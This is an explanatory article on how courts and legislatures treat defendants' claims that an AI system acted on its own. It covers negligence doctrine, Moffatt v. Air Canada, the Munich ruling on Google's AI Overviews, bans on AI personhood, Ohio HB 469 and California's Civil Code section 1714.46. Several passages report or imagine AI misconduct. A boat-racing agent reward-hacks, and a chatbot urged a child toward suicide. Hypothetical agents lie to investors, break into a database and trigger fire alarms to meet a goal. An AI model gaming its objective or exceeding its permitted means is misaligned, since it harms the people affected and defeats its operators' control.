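# Legal treatment of the claim that an AI system acted on its own

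## What a defendant means by saying the AI acted on its own

An autonomy claim is a defendant's argument that an AI system, rather than the defendant, did the act in dispute. The defendant may be the developer who built or trained the system, or the deployer who used it in a business or service. The argument can arise after an injury, in a dispute over a deal made by software, or in a criminal prosecution. Courts have rarely faced it so far. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected one version in a small dispute over wrong information from Air Canada's chatbot, and California has since passed a statute against such claims.

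The argument matters because an AI system is not a legal person, meaning a human being or organization that can hold rights, owe duties and be sued. If the defendant escapes liability by blaming the system, the injured party may have nobody else to pursue. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, calls this a "liability gap". The paper adds that a gap is not automatically a defect, since people and companies already cause plenty of harm for which nobody is liable.

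### Fixed-rule software and AI agents

For much of the twentieth century, programmers built AI by writing its rules. The same input gave the same output, and if the output did damage, an investigator could in principle find the rule responsible and the person who wrote it. Machine-learning systems, including the language models behind today's chatbots, learn patterns from data instead, and even their developers often cannot explain why a system produced a particular output.

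An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several actions, such as sending messages, making purchases or running code, with little human input between them. In the Law Commission's example, a user gives one instruction to arrange a holiday, and the agent picks a destination, searches for rooms within the budget, books the flights through a web browser and downloads the boarding passes. If the hotel also has an agent, the two agents might agree the price between them. An older booking program also runs without a human watching, but it follows steps that somebody chose in advance, while an agent works out the steps itself from the goal a human gives it.

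The steps an AI system takes can be odd. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill behind California's statute, recounts what happened when Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was developing a system that taught itself to play a boat-racing video game. The system scored more points by circling in a harbor, ramming other boats and catching fire than by winning the race. Nobody planned that behavior, but somebody chose to reward points, and much of the argument over autonomy claims is about how far such a choice makes a person answerable for what follows.

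### Torts, contracts and crimes

The USC Law Library's *Tort Law Research Guide* defines a tort as a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can give a remedy, usually money. For example, a driver who runs over a stranger commits a tort. A contract claim is based on a broken promise between the parties, as when a seller takes payment and never ships the goods. A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes and punishes.

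The standard of proof also differs. In a civil case, the person suing (the plaintiff, or in England the claimant) typically has to show that the alleged facts are more likely true than not. A prosecutor has to prove them beyond a reasonable doubt, so uncertainty about what went on inside an AI system helps a criminal defendant more than a civil one.

Most of the tort cases turn on negligence, which is roughly carelessness that hurts somebody. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of the US Congress, divides it into elements, all of which the plaintiff must ordinarily prove:

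- Duty: a motorist owes other road users reasonable care.
- Breach: the motorist looks at a phone instead of the road.
- Causation: the car hits a cyclist whom the motorist would have avoided by looking.
- Damage: the cyclist breaks a leg.

To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between them was direct enough for the law to count it (proximate cause). A defendant is typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated. The type of damage also matters, particularly for AI agents, because courts are less willing to hear negligence claims over purely financial loss, and an agent that trades or makes bookings will mostly do financial harm.

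Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. A buyer burned by a defective kettle can recover damages from the shop that sold it, however careful the shop was, but must still prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn. Strict liability also covers abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Foreseeability limits both forms of strict liability, according to *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI.

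Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. If a delivery driver carelessly causes a crash in the company van while on company business, the employer pays. The employer ordinarily does not pay for what the driver does outside the job. The doctrine currently requires a human wrongdoer, which an AI system is not. *Insuring emerging risks* calls it plausible that the doctrine could extend to AI agents acting for their designers or users. That extension would not necessarily end the autonomy claim because, as the Assembly committee's staff noted, the owner of a rogue system might then argue that the system had acted outside the scope of its duties.

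Most crimes and some torts also have a mental element, meaning they require intention, knowledge or recklessness. A witness who repeats a falsehood in court, for example, commits perjury only if they knew it was false or did not believe it was true.

### Denials and affirmative defenses

A defendant can resist a lawsuit by denying something the plaintiff has to prove, or by raising an affirmative defense, which is a reason for escaping liability even if everything the plaintiff must prove is true. For example, a man sued for battery by his neighbor might deny that he touched her, or he might raise the affirmative defense that she had agreed to a boxing match. *The Forgotten Pleading* (St. Eve and Zuckerman, 2013) treats the two as separate types of defense in US federal courts, where the rules require a defendant to state an affirmative defense expressly in the written answer to the complaint.

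A ruling unrelated to AI shows why the label "affirmative defense" matters. In *Smith v. North Star Charter School* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2011), two dismissed school administrators asked the judge to strike nearly all of the defendants' more than fifty affirmative defenses. The judge struck "lack of causation" and the assertion that the defendants had acted reasonably, because both merely disputed things the administrators had to prove anyway. But the judge added that the defendants could still argue both points as part of their denial.

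The same could happen with an autonomy claim. If a legislature forbids the defense "the AI did it autonomously," a defendant can no longer use it to escape liability once the plaintiff has proved the case, but may still be able to argue that the plaintiff has not proved it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) interprets California's bill this way, contrary to industry groups' fear that the bill would shut out evidence on causation and foreseeability.

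### Five versions of the claim

A defendant who says "the AI acted on its own" can mean at least five things, most of which are denials.

| What the defendant means | What it attacks | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| A different person did it | That the act was the defendant's at all | Denial |
| The AI's act broke the chain of causation | Proximate cause | Affirmative defense in California |
| Nobody could have foreseen it, so nobody was careless | Breach and proximate cause | Denial |
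| No human knew or intended it | The mental element | Denial |
| Someone else was the operator | Duty, and whose breach it was | Denial, unless a statute settles it |

Blaming a different person is the weakest of these when the "person" is the software, because the law does not recognize software as a person. Even if a court did treat it as one, the court could still hold a company responsible for carelessly releasing it. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation*, part of the state's standard instructions for civil juries, includes a 2013 ruling that a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in the harm stays responsible even if "some other person, condition, or event" was also a substantial factor.

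A defendant who argues that the AI's act broke the chain of causation is calling that act a superseding cause, a later event that a court treats as cutting the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) is the jury instruction for cases where the later event is a third party's misconduct. The defendant must prove that the misconduct came after the defendant's own conduct, that a reasonable person would consider it highly unusual or extraordinary, that the defendant had no reason to expect it, and that it led to a different kind of harm than the defendant's conduct could have been expected to cause.

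An AI system is not a third party in the ordinary sense. But California courts also refer to an act of a third person "or other force", and one has accepted that an unforeseeable bankruptcy can qualify, so an AI output might in principle qualify too. One factor courts weigh is whether the intervening force operated independently of the situation that the defendant's negligence created. The output of a system that the defendant chose, configured and switched on seems unlikely to count as independent.

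Whether superseding cause is an affirmative defense is also debatable. A California appeals court suggested in 1965 that a finding of superseding cause is really a finding that the harm was outside the risk the defendant created. On that view, arguing superseding cause is close to denying proximate cause, and a statute that bans a "defense" may not bar the argument entirely.

A plaintiff can fail to prove causation even if the defendant never argues that the AI acted on its own. If nobody knows why the system produced its output, it may be hard to prove that better training or testing would have prevented it. The Law Gazette reported that a 2026 English legal statement on AI harms identified possible liability gaps in such cases.

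The argument that no human knew or intended the act is much stronger, at least in criminal law. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors without anyone checking the messages. The system has learned that false statements bring in more money, so it makes them. An English statute of 2012 makes it a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly. But the employees did not know about them, and a company generally has a guilty state of mind only if a court can attribute some relevant person's state of mind to it. Recklessness would require the company to have been aware of the risk of false statements and to have taken it unreasonably. The Law Commission thinks both could be difficult to prove. Presumably a company that had already caught the system making false statements would find recklessness harder to deny.

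Saying that someone else was the operator shifts attention to another person or company. This claim can have a real basis, because many firms may be involved in one system. In the Law Commission's example of an AI tool for medical diagnosis, the healthcare provider uses the tool and can stop using it, but had little control over its design. The firm that prepared the training data has no contact with patients but may have greatly influenced the tool. It is currently unclear which of them owes the patient a duty. Legislators can settle such questions in advance. According to the policy group interface, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from criminal liability for how a car drives itself and makes the companies behind the car responsible.

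In a milder form of the same argument, the defendant asks only to pay less. Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility for a loss among several parties by percentage, so a developer might argue that a careless deployer should bear most of the loss.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that kind. Usually, no one needs to have expected the exact course of events. A 2013 California decision, quoted in the Judicial Council of California's instruction, requires "the general character of the event or harm" to be foreseeable, not its precise nature or manner of occurrence.

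That distinction is crucial for AI systems because no developer can predict the individual sentences a language model will write next month. If liability required such predictions, the defense that "nobody could have foreseen it" would succeed nearly every time.

The Law Commission considers a household robot that cleans and does small repairs unsupervised. Its makers designed it to recognize people and avoid hurting them, and it passed an enormous number of tests without causing an injury, but it injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody can find out why. It may have mistaken the child for rubbish, or calculated that the house would stay cleaner if the child could not make a mess. The makers could argue that the injury was unforeseeable, but they would struggle, because even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and it is foreseeable that a machine moving around the same rooms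 as an infant might hurt the child, whatever the reason.

The makers may still win. If they took all reasonable precautions, they did not breach their duty and so were not negligent. In the argument "nobody could have foreseen it, so nobody was careless", the premise is probably false for the robot, but the conclusion may well be true. A defendant with good testing records would do better to rely on those than on the machine's independence.

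Strange behavior by an AI does not by itself excuse a defendant either. In 1970 a California court warned that "extraordinary" can mean either unpredictable or outside what an ordinary person would do, and that only unpredictability is an excuse. For example, few human lawyers would invent a court case and quotations from it, but language models have done so often enough that a lawyer who relies on one has every reason to expect it.

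A remaining question is how broadly to describe the "kind" of harm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued the 2026 English statement, which does not bind courts. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the panel considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The panel expects much to depend on what the system can do and how closely somebody supervised it, or should have.

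Suppose a shopping agent, told to find the lowest price, breaks into a retailer's database and changes a price. The retailer's lawyer will say the system pursued its goal by means nobody approved, which researchers have documented many times. The defendant's lawyer will say a shopping assistant broke into a database. Both descriptions are accurate, and a court can't choose between them using the rule about kinds of harm alone.

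## Air Canada's chatbot and the idea of software as a separate person

The best-known ruling on an autonomy claim came from a dispute over two airline tickets. On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline has reduced fares for travel because of a death in the immediate family, and Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about them. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

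The chatbot's reply was wrong, and it linked to another page of the website where Air Canada ruled out bereavement claims made after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the refund within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline for the next few months. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

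Moffatt took the matter to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which is roughly the careless giving of false information to somebody who relies on it and loses by it. He found all five elements:

- Duty of care: Air Canada was selling Moffatt a service, so it had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate.
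- A false or misleading statement: the chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's actual policy.
- Negligence: Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- Reasonable reliance: Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
- Damage: Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay full fare.

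Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

### What Air Canada argued

According to Rivers, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The airline did not explain why. Rivers wrote that it was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission. In his view, the chatbot was simply part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page.

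Retellings of the case often drop Rivers's words "in effect". The phrase "separate legal entity" is his own reading of the airline's argument, and nothing in his decision shows that the airline used it. An employee represented Air Canada, and its other arguments were not much better prepared. For example, it relied on its tariff's terms without giving the tribunal a copy. The separate-entity argument may have been a clumsy line in a small-claims response rather than a theory that the airline's lawyers had worked out.

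The ruling also does not bind other courts. The tribunal exists to settle disputes quickly and informally, and Rivers decided this one on written submissions. The damages calculation contains two ten-dollar errors, both against Moffatt, whose damages should have been C$670.88 by the tribunal's own method. California legislators still used the case as their example when they considered claims that an AI had acted autonomously, and legislators elsewhere have proposed bills on chatbot misinformation.

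Barry Sookman, a Canadian lawyer who wrote a textbook on computer law, regrets that the decision explains so little about why Air Canada was negligent. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. It could have described how it trained and tested the system, and argued that it had not been careless even though the answer was wrong. That would have been a much better defense than the one Rivers rejected, and Sookman suspects that it will decide future cases. He also notes a report that Air Canada had not built the chatbot with AI. If that is right, we can learn little from the case about how courts will treat a language model.

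### Tool or agent

Rivers did not have to settle what a chatbot is in law, because Air Canada's argument fails on either answer.

A chatbot is not a legal person anywhere today, so only Air Canada can have made the statement to Moffatt, using software as it might have used a printed leaflet. Courts reached this view long before chatbots. In a case that Sookman quotes, a British Columbia judge agreed with Sookman's textbook that a computer program is a tool of whoever uses it, and added, "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question." In 1972 a US appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had issued, reasoning that a computer operates only as its human programmers direct it.

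That last reason suits fixed-rule software, but it is weaker for language models because nobody at an airline writes a model's answers. A defendant could argue that the old cases rest on a premise that is no longer true. Rivers's reason holds up better because a company that puts a system in front of its customers chose to do so and benefits from the answers, however the software produces them.

Air Canada would be no better off if the chatbot were a person acting as its agent, which in law means someone who acts on another's behalf. A company is normally responsible for what its "agents, servants, or representatives" tell customers.

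Air Canada might invoke the exception for agents who exceed their authority and argue that it never authorized the chatbot to promise late refunds. But courts also consider apparent authority, meaning what a customer could reasonably believe from how the company presented the agent. If a ticket clerk misstates the refund policy, the airline is typically responsible even if a manager had told the clerk never to discuss refunds, because the customer cannot see that instruction. The same reasoning applies to the chatbot, since customers could not see any limits Air Canada had placed on what it could promise.

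The exception could defeat a claim by a customer who had good reason to doubt the chatbot, but the airline would win that case without it. Someone who spends an hour coaxing an airline's chatbot into promising free flights for life cannot reasonably believe that the airline agreed. Relying on that promise would be unreasonable even if it had appeared on an ordinary web page.

Liability to strangers is harder to establish, because apparent authority protects only people who relied on appearances. If someone's AI shopping agent breaks into a retailer's database, the retailer can't use that doctrine and would need to argue vicarious liability instead. The deployer could reply that the break-in was outside the software's duties. This defense is probably the most useful one a defendant could get from treating software as a person, but the defendant would first have to persuade a court that software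 can have job duties and act outside them.

### Google's AI summaries

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google, a better-prepared defendant than Air Canada, to stop publishing false claims about two local publishing companies. The claims had appeared in AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries Google shows with its search results.

In January 2026, somebody searched for one publisher's name together with the German word for "fraud scheme", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The resulting summary began with "Yes", described subscription traps and invoices for phone calls that never took place, and ended with advice on what to do about them. Google's system had confused the publishers with other firms that were dubious. None of the web pages linked in the summary connected the publishers with those firms. The publishers' lawyers complained on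 February 2, by letter and email and then through an online form that Google pointed them to, but a search on February 10 still produced a similar summary.

German law distinguishes direct from indirect interferers, as Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains. An ordinary search engine is an indirect interferer, so its operator only has to act after learning of an obvious violation. The Munich judges decided that Google was a direct interferer, because the summaries were its own content. They rejected several defenses along the way:

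- Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information. The judges replied that the summary had its own wording and structure, and included statements found in none of the sources.
- Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared the summary to a newspaper headline, for which a publisher is liable if it makes sense on its own, whatever the article inside says.
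- Google claimed the protection that German courts give search engines. The judges replied that people need search engines to use the internet but do not need AI summaries.
- Google claimed the protection that EU law gives companies hosting other people's content. This failed because the content was Google's.

Google blamed the people who wrote the web pages rather than arguing that its AI was a separate person. But the ruling matters for autonomy claims because the judges repeatedly called the summaries independent statements and treated that independence as a reason to hold Google liable. Since the system had composed the false sentences itself, the publishers could not sue the owners of the underlying web pages. The judges reasoned that if Google had only a search engine's limited duties, the publishers would have had no adequate protection against false claims that were not obviously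 unlawful. Google was responsible for the results because only Google could influence the algorithms.

The ruling is a preliminary injunction and awards no damages. German law allows this kind of injunction without a finding of fault, so the judges did not have to decide whether Google had been careless, which a court awarding damages ordinarily would. They also turned down part of the publishers' request and made Google pay 80% of the court costs. Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google said it would appeal.

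Other German courts have mostly ruled the same way. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false summary. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court dismissed that particular claim because the summary was not false when read in full. Vetrugno adds rulings from Hamburg and Hamm and calls the pattern convergence, but that may be premature. Days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court hearing a trademark and competition claim over imitation perfumes, reportedly treated the summaries as a format for search results and not as Google's own content. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle some of this, since the Hamm court has allowed an appeal to it.

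### State laws against AI personhood

Some US legislatures have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI rather than leave the question to judges. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Idaho and Utah laws prevent government bodies from recognizing an AI system as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

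Liability was not always the main concern. Tony Rost points out in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's list of eleven categories excluded from legal personhood. Washington's bill lists AI alongside weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. Its sponsor introduced it three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to a river.

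Legislators elsewhere have drafted bills with autonomy claims in mind. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026 whose sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". In September 2026, James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to confirm that AI is neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability. It is unclear whether Tennessee has enacted a ban on AI personhood. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) lists one among the measures the governor signed that spring, but Rost still counted Tennessee's bill as pending in June.

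A ban on legal personhood for AI by itself rules out only the weakest autonomy claim, that the software is a separate person. A defendant can still deny foreseeability or intent, because neither argument requires the software to be a person.

Rost objects that the laws are permanent. None of those he reviewed expires or requires legislators to reconsider it as the science of consciousness develops. He accepts the concern about companies blaming their software, but thinks a ban that lapses after ten years unless renewed would address it equally well. This seems right, since a legislature can make companies pay for what their software does without deciding whether the software is conscious. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026.

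### Ohio House Bill 469

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would ban AI personhood and assign responsibility for harm. Its sponsor, Representative Thad Claggett, wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", as quoted in Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). Five sections of the bill are directly relevant to claims that an AI system acted on its own.

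| Section | What it would do | Effect on an autonomy claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1357.02 | Classes AI systems as nonsentient for all purposes of Ohio law and denies them legal personhood | Rules out the argument that the software is a separate person |
| 1357.06 | Makes the owner or user who "directed or employed" the AI responsible for any direct or indirect harm, even after misuse; developers and manufacturers may be liable for defects | Names a human or company to pay |
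| 1357.07 | Requires owners to oversee systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety; inadequate supervision against foreseeable risk may be negligence | Turns the absence of human supervision into a ground for liability |
| 1357.08 | Makes AI systems incapable of bearing liability and voids any attempt to hold one liable | Presumably stops a defendant from asking a jury to assign the software a share of the fault |
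| 1357.10 | Prevents labels such as "aligned" or "ethically trained" from excusing an owner or developer on their own | Leaves owners to demonstrate adequate safety features and controls |

The hardest question is whether section 1357.06 imposes strict liability. It does not mention carelessness or foreseeability, so an owner might have to pay for harm that no reasonable person would have expected. But if owners were always liable, section 1357.07, under which poor supervision "may constitute negligence", would serve little purpose. A court could read the two sections together and conclude that owners pay only when they were careless, in which case they could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

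The bill is also unclear about developers. Its definition of "owner" includes anyone who "creates" an AI system, which seems to cover them. Yet section 1357.06 protects developers from liability for a user's misuse or intentional wrongdoing unless negligence or a design defect is proven. The bill defines "emergent properties", meaning unanticipated behaviors that nobody specifically programmed, but never uses the term. Autonomy claims are usually about such behaviors, so perhaps an earlier draft had a rule for them.

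House Bill 469 is unlikely to become law in its current form. The House Technology and Innovation Committee, which Claggett chairs, held three hearings on it in October and November 2025. The technology industry group TechNet testified against it at the last one (Ohio Senate, *House Bill 469 Committee Activity*). In November 2026, *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* (Ford, 2026) reported that eight AI bills were pending in that committee and that Ohio was unlikely to pass major AI rules before the end of the year. If the bill hasn't passed by then, when the legislative session ends, supporters would have to reintroduce it.

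### The case for electronic persons

In a non-binding resolution in February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to examine several ways of handling harm caused by robots. One was to eventually make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a status. In October 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

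Software wouldn't have to be conscious to be a legal person. A corporation isn't conscious, and the law treats it as a person because it is convenient to have something that can own money and be sued. A delivery robot that knocks down a pedestrian might have been built by one firm, run on software trained by another and been maintained by a third. Today the pedestrian may have to find out which of them was careless, and she gets nothing in negligence if none of them was. If the robot were a legal person with its own fund, and were strictly liable, she could claim from the fund straight away and leave the firms to argue about who should refill it.

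This arrangement causes trouble when the fund runs out. Suppose it holds $1 million and the robot causes $20 million of damage. If the firms behind the robot must pay the rest, the fund works like an insurance policy and the robot's personhood adds little. If they don't have to pay, the victims lose $19 million. The firms would also have less reason to prevent accidents, since they could never lose more than they had put in.

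Companies can already try to avoid liability by placing a risky business in a subsidiary with hardly any money. Courts sometimes respond by making the parent company pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. House Bill 469 would allow this when someone has intentionally underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages. If AI systems were legal persons, courts would need a similar rule for them. They would also have to decide which software counts as the person when thousands of copies of a model are running at once. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) opposes any personhood for today's most advanced AI systems and recommends keeping them under human control.

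A legislature that likes the fund can provide one without making the robot a legal person, by requiring whoever deploys the robot to insure it. Many countries have long required insurance for cars without making them legal persons, and a pedestrian hit by a car can usually collect from the driver's insurer.

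## California and Utah: statutes that bar the claim

A ban on AI personhood stops a defendant from calling its software a person, but the defendant can still argue that the software did the damage by itself. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars that argument in civil lawsuits. The governor signed the bill on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. Utah passed a narrower rule in 2024 for consumer protection cases.

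### The text of section 1714.46

Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" that affect the physical or virtual world. The legislature copied this definition from a 2024 law. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought it covered everything from search engines to the most advanced AI models. The word "infer" presumably excludes fixed-rule software, such as a thermostat that turns on the heating at 65 degrees. This exclusion won't help many defendants, because courts have long treated such software as a tool of whoever uses it.

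The ban, in subdivision (b), applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that the plaintiff alleges caused harm. Baker Botts, a law firm, lists four kinds of company that this covers: the developer of the underlying model, a firm that customizes it, a firm that builds it into a product, and the business that deploys it. The deployer can't make the argument even if it had little insight into how the model works. The ban would also cover individuals, such as a homeowner with a robot lawnmower. The Senate Appropriations Committee warned that state and local agencies that use AI might face more liability and higher insurance costs.

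The claim that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" is no longer a defense for any of these defendants, so it cannot win the case. They also "may not assert" it, which suggests that they may not even raise the argument. A judge could therefore strike it from the written answer or stop a lawyer from presenting it to the jury. The section does not define "autonomously", which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting it.

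Subdivision (c) preserves two things:

- "Any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability."
- "Other evidence relevant to the comparative fault of any other person or entity."

The wording is awkward, because evidence is not a type of affirmative defense and the plaintiff ordinarily has to prove causation and foreseeability anyway. But the practical effect is mostly clear. If a hospital's diagnostic AI misses a tumor, the hospital may show that the tumor was already untreatable or that the software vendor had hidden a known flaw. It can't ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the AI, because software is not a person and presumably not an "entity" either.

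The act has no rule for harm that occurred before 2026. A court might treat the ban as a matter of trial procedure, in which case it could apply to any later trial.

### How the bill changed

The California bill, as Assembly Member Maggy Krell introduced it on January 24, 2025, contained only the definition and the ban. It covered defendants who "developed or used" AI. An amendment on April 28 added "modified", which probably matters most for a firm that adapts another company's model and sells the result. Without that word, the firm could have argued that the other company developed the model and that only its own customers used it.

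There was little evidence that anyone needed the ban. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reported "no examples of defendants successfully utilizing such defenses", and the only attempt it described was Air Canada's. The Assembly privacy committee's staff called the defense "theoretical" and said that nobody appeared to have used it in California and that it probably would not work. According to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a staff analysis for the final vote, defendants in AI cases had relied on other arguments. Some invoked free speech or Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Others argued that the plaintiff had not proved the elements of the claim.

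In *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor, the Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's two sponsors, described a chatbot that urged a user to die by suicide after the user had identified as a child. When a researcher complained, the company, Glimpse AI, refused to act and described moderation as "censorship" of its "AI's language and thoughts". A lawyer might easily turn that response into a legal defense, though it was not made in court. The sponsors did not want to wait for that to happen, and pointed out that courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability rules as a corner store.

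TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. In a joint letter, they accepted its aim but feared a court could use it to exclude "any evidence related to an AI or automated system", even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The worry was reasonable, because a company that can't tell the jury what its AI did will struggle to explain the accident.

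The Senate committee replied in June that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element and that defendants could still present rebuttal evidence. On September 2, the Senate wrote that assurance into the bill by adding subdivision (c), which covers the same three subjects as the joint letter. The Senate then passed the bill 38 to 0, and the Assembly accepted the changes 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

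The Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that the Senate amendments had "removed opposition to the bill". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) still listed TechNet and the Chamber as opponents on September 2, the day of the amendment. The two groups may have dropped their objections over the following week.

### A narrow and a broad reading

Subdivision (c) resolved the concern about evidence but left a harder problem, because it expressly lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability. The Assembly's analysis for the final vote predicts that defendants will argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose".

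If the two conflict, the statute controls. The sentence in the analysis is also older than subdivision (c). The Assembly privacy committee had already quoted it in May, from the Assembly Judiciary Committee's earlier analysis, so staff may have carried it over without asking whether it still fit. A court therefore has good reason to give it little weight, although Assembly members had it in front of them when they voted.

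That leaves at least two plausible readings of the ban. On the narrow reading, a defendant loses only the bare excuse that the AI did it. The defendant can still make any other argument, including that the AI's behavior was so unforeseeable that it was a superseding cause. The Senate committee's comments support this reading, as does Baker Botts, which describes the law as removing "one specific argument". The Children's Advocacy Institute seems to have understood the bill in much the same way, since it told the governor that makers and users of AI would be "equally responsible or not responsible" for harm as those of any other machine.

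On the broad reading, the AI's own behavior can never be a superseding cause, but a defendant could still blame another intervening event, such as a burglar tampering with the system. A second passage in the Assembly's analysis supports this reading, explaining that the bill stops defendants from presenting an AI's conduct as an "independent cause". The section's wording also supports it, since saying that an AI "autonomously caused" harm is a claim about causation. Subdivision (c) preserves any "other" affirmative defense, so the legislature apparently considered the banned argument an affirmative defense, which is how California's jury instructions treat superseding cause.

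A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the choice. A landlord installs an AI heating system and tells it to cut the energy bill. The manufacturer recommends a month's trial under supervision, but the landlord skips it. The system is allowed to turn the heating down when the building is empty, and it learns to empty the building by setting off the fire alarm. A trial would have exposed this behavior. During one false alarm, a tenant falls on the stairs and breaks her ankle, and she sues the landlord for negligence.

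| The landlord's argument | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The system did it, so I am not liable | Barred | Barred |
| No reasonable landlord would have expected trouble, so skipping the trial was not careless | Allowed | Allowed |
| The system's behavior was so extraordinary that it broke the chain of causation | Allowed | Barred |
| A fall on the stairs is not the kind of harm that a heating trial is meant to prevent | Allowed | Allowed |
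| The manufacturer should have kept the system away from the fire alarm | Allowed | Allowed |

The readings differ on only one argument, and the landlord would probably lose that argument anyway, since he set the system up himself.

He could also use nearly the same evidence to argue that a fall on the stairs was the wrong kind of harm. This might suit him better, because the tenant has to prove that her injury was a close enough consequence of the missing trial, while he would have to prove a superseding cause. So even the broad reading would restrict defendants less than it first appears to.

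The broad reading seems to fit the words of the statute better, and it gives subdivision (b) a practical effect. If the ban covers only the bare excuse, it abolishes a defense that no court is known to have accepted. But legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm what everyone assumes, and the Assembly privacy committee described this bill as codifying the "obvious". A judge who thinks that superseding cause is just another way of denying proximate cause, as a California court suggested in 1965, may also find it hard to bar one without the other.

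### Whether the law creates strict liability

TechNet also claimed that the bill risked "imposing a strict liability for any harm allegedly associated with AI". In its view, the ban would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error.

Section 1714.46, as enacted, does not change the burden of proof, so a plaintiff who sues for negligence still has to prove that the defendant was careless.

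The Assembly's analysis gives the example of XYZ Corp., which sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, XYZ skips several recommended safety steps and does not adequately test how the software handles construction zones. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and severely injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian can win because XYZ did not adequately test the software, and the software's "decision" to accelerate does not excuse the company.

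But if XYZ had taken every reasonable precaution and the car had sped up anyway, the pedestrian's negligence claim would fail because XYZ would not have breached its duty. Section 1714.46 would not change that. XYZ could also argue, as in the Assembly's version, that the car's manufacturer should have included a manual override. The pedestrian's damages would then fall in proportion to the manufacturer's share of the fault.

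The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy supported the bill but also acknowledged that it did not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their case. The group wanted the state to establish a full liability regime for AI.

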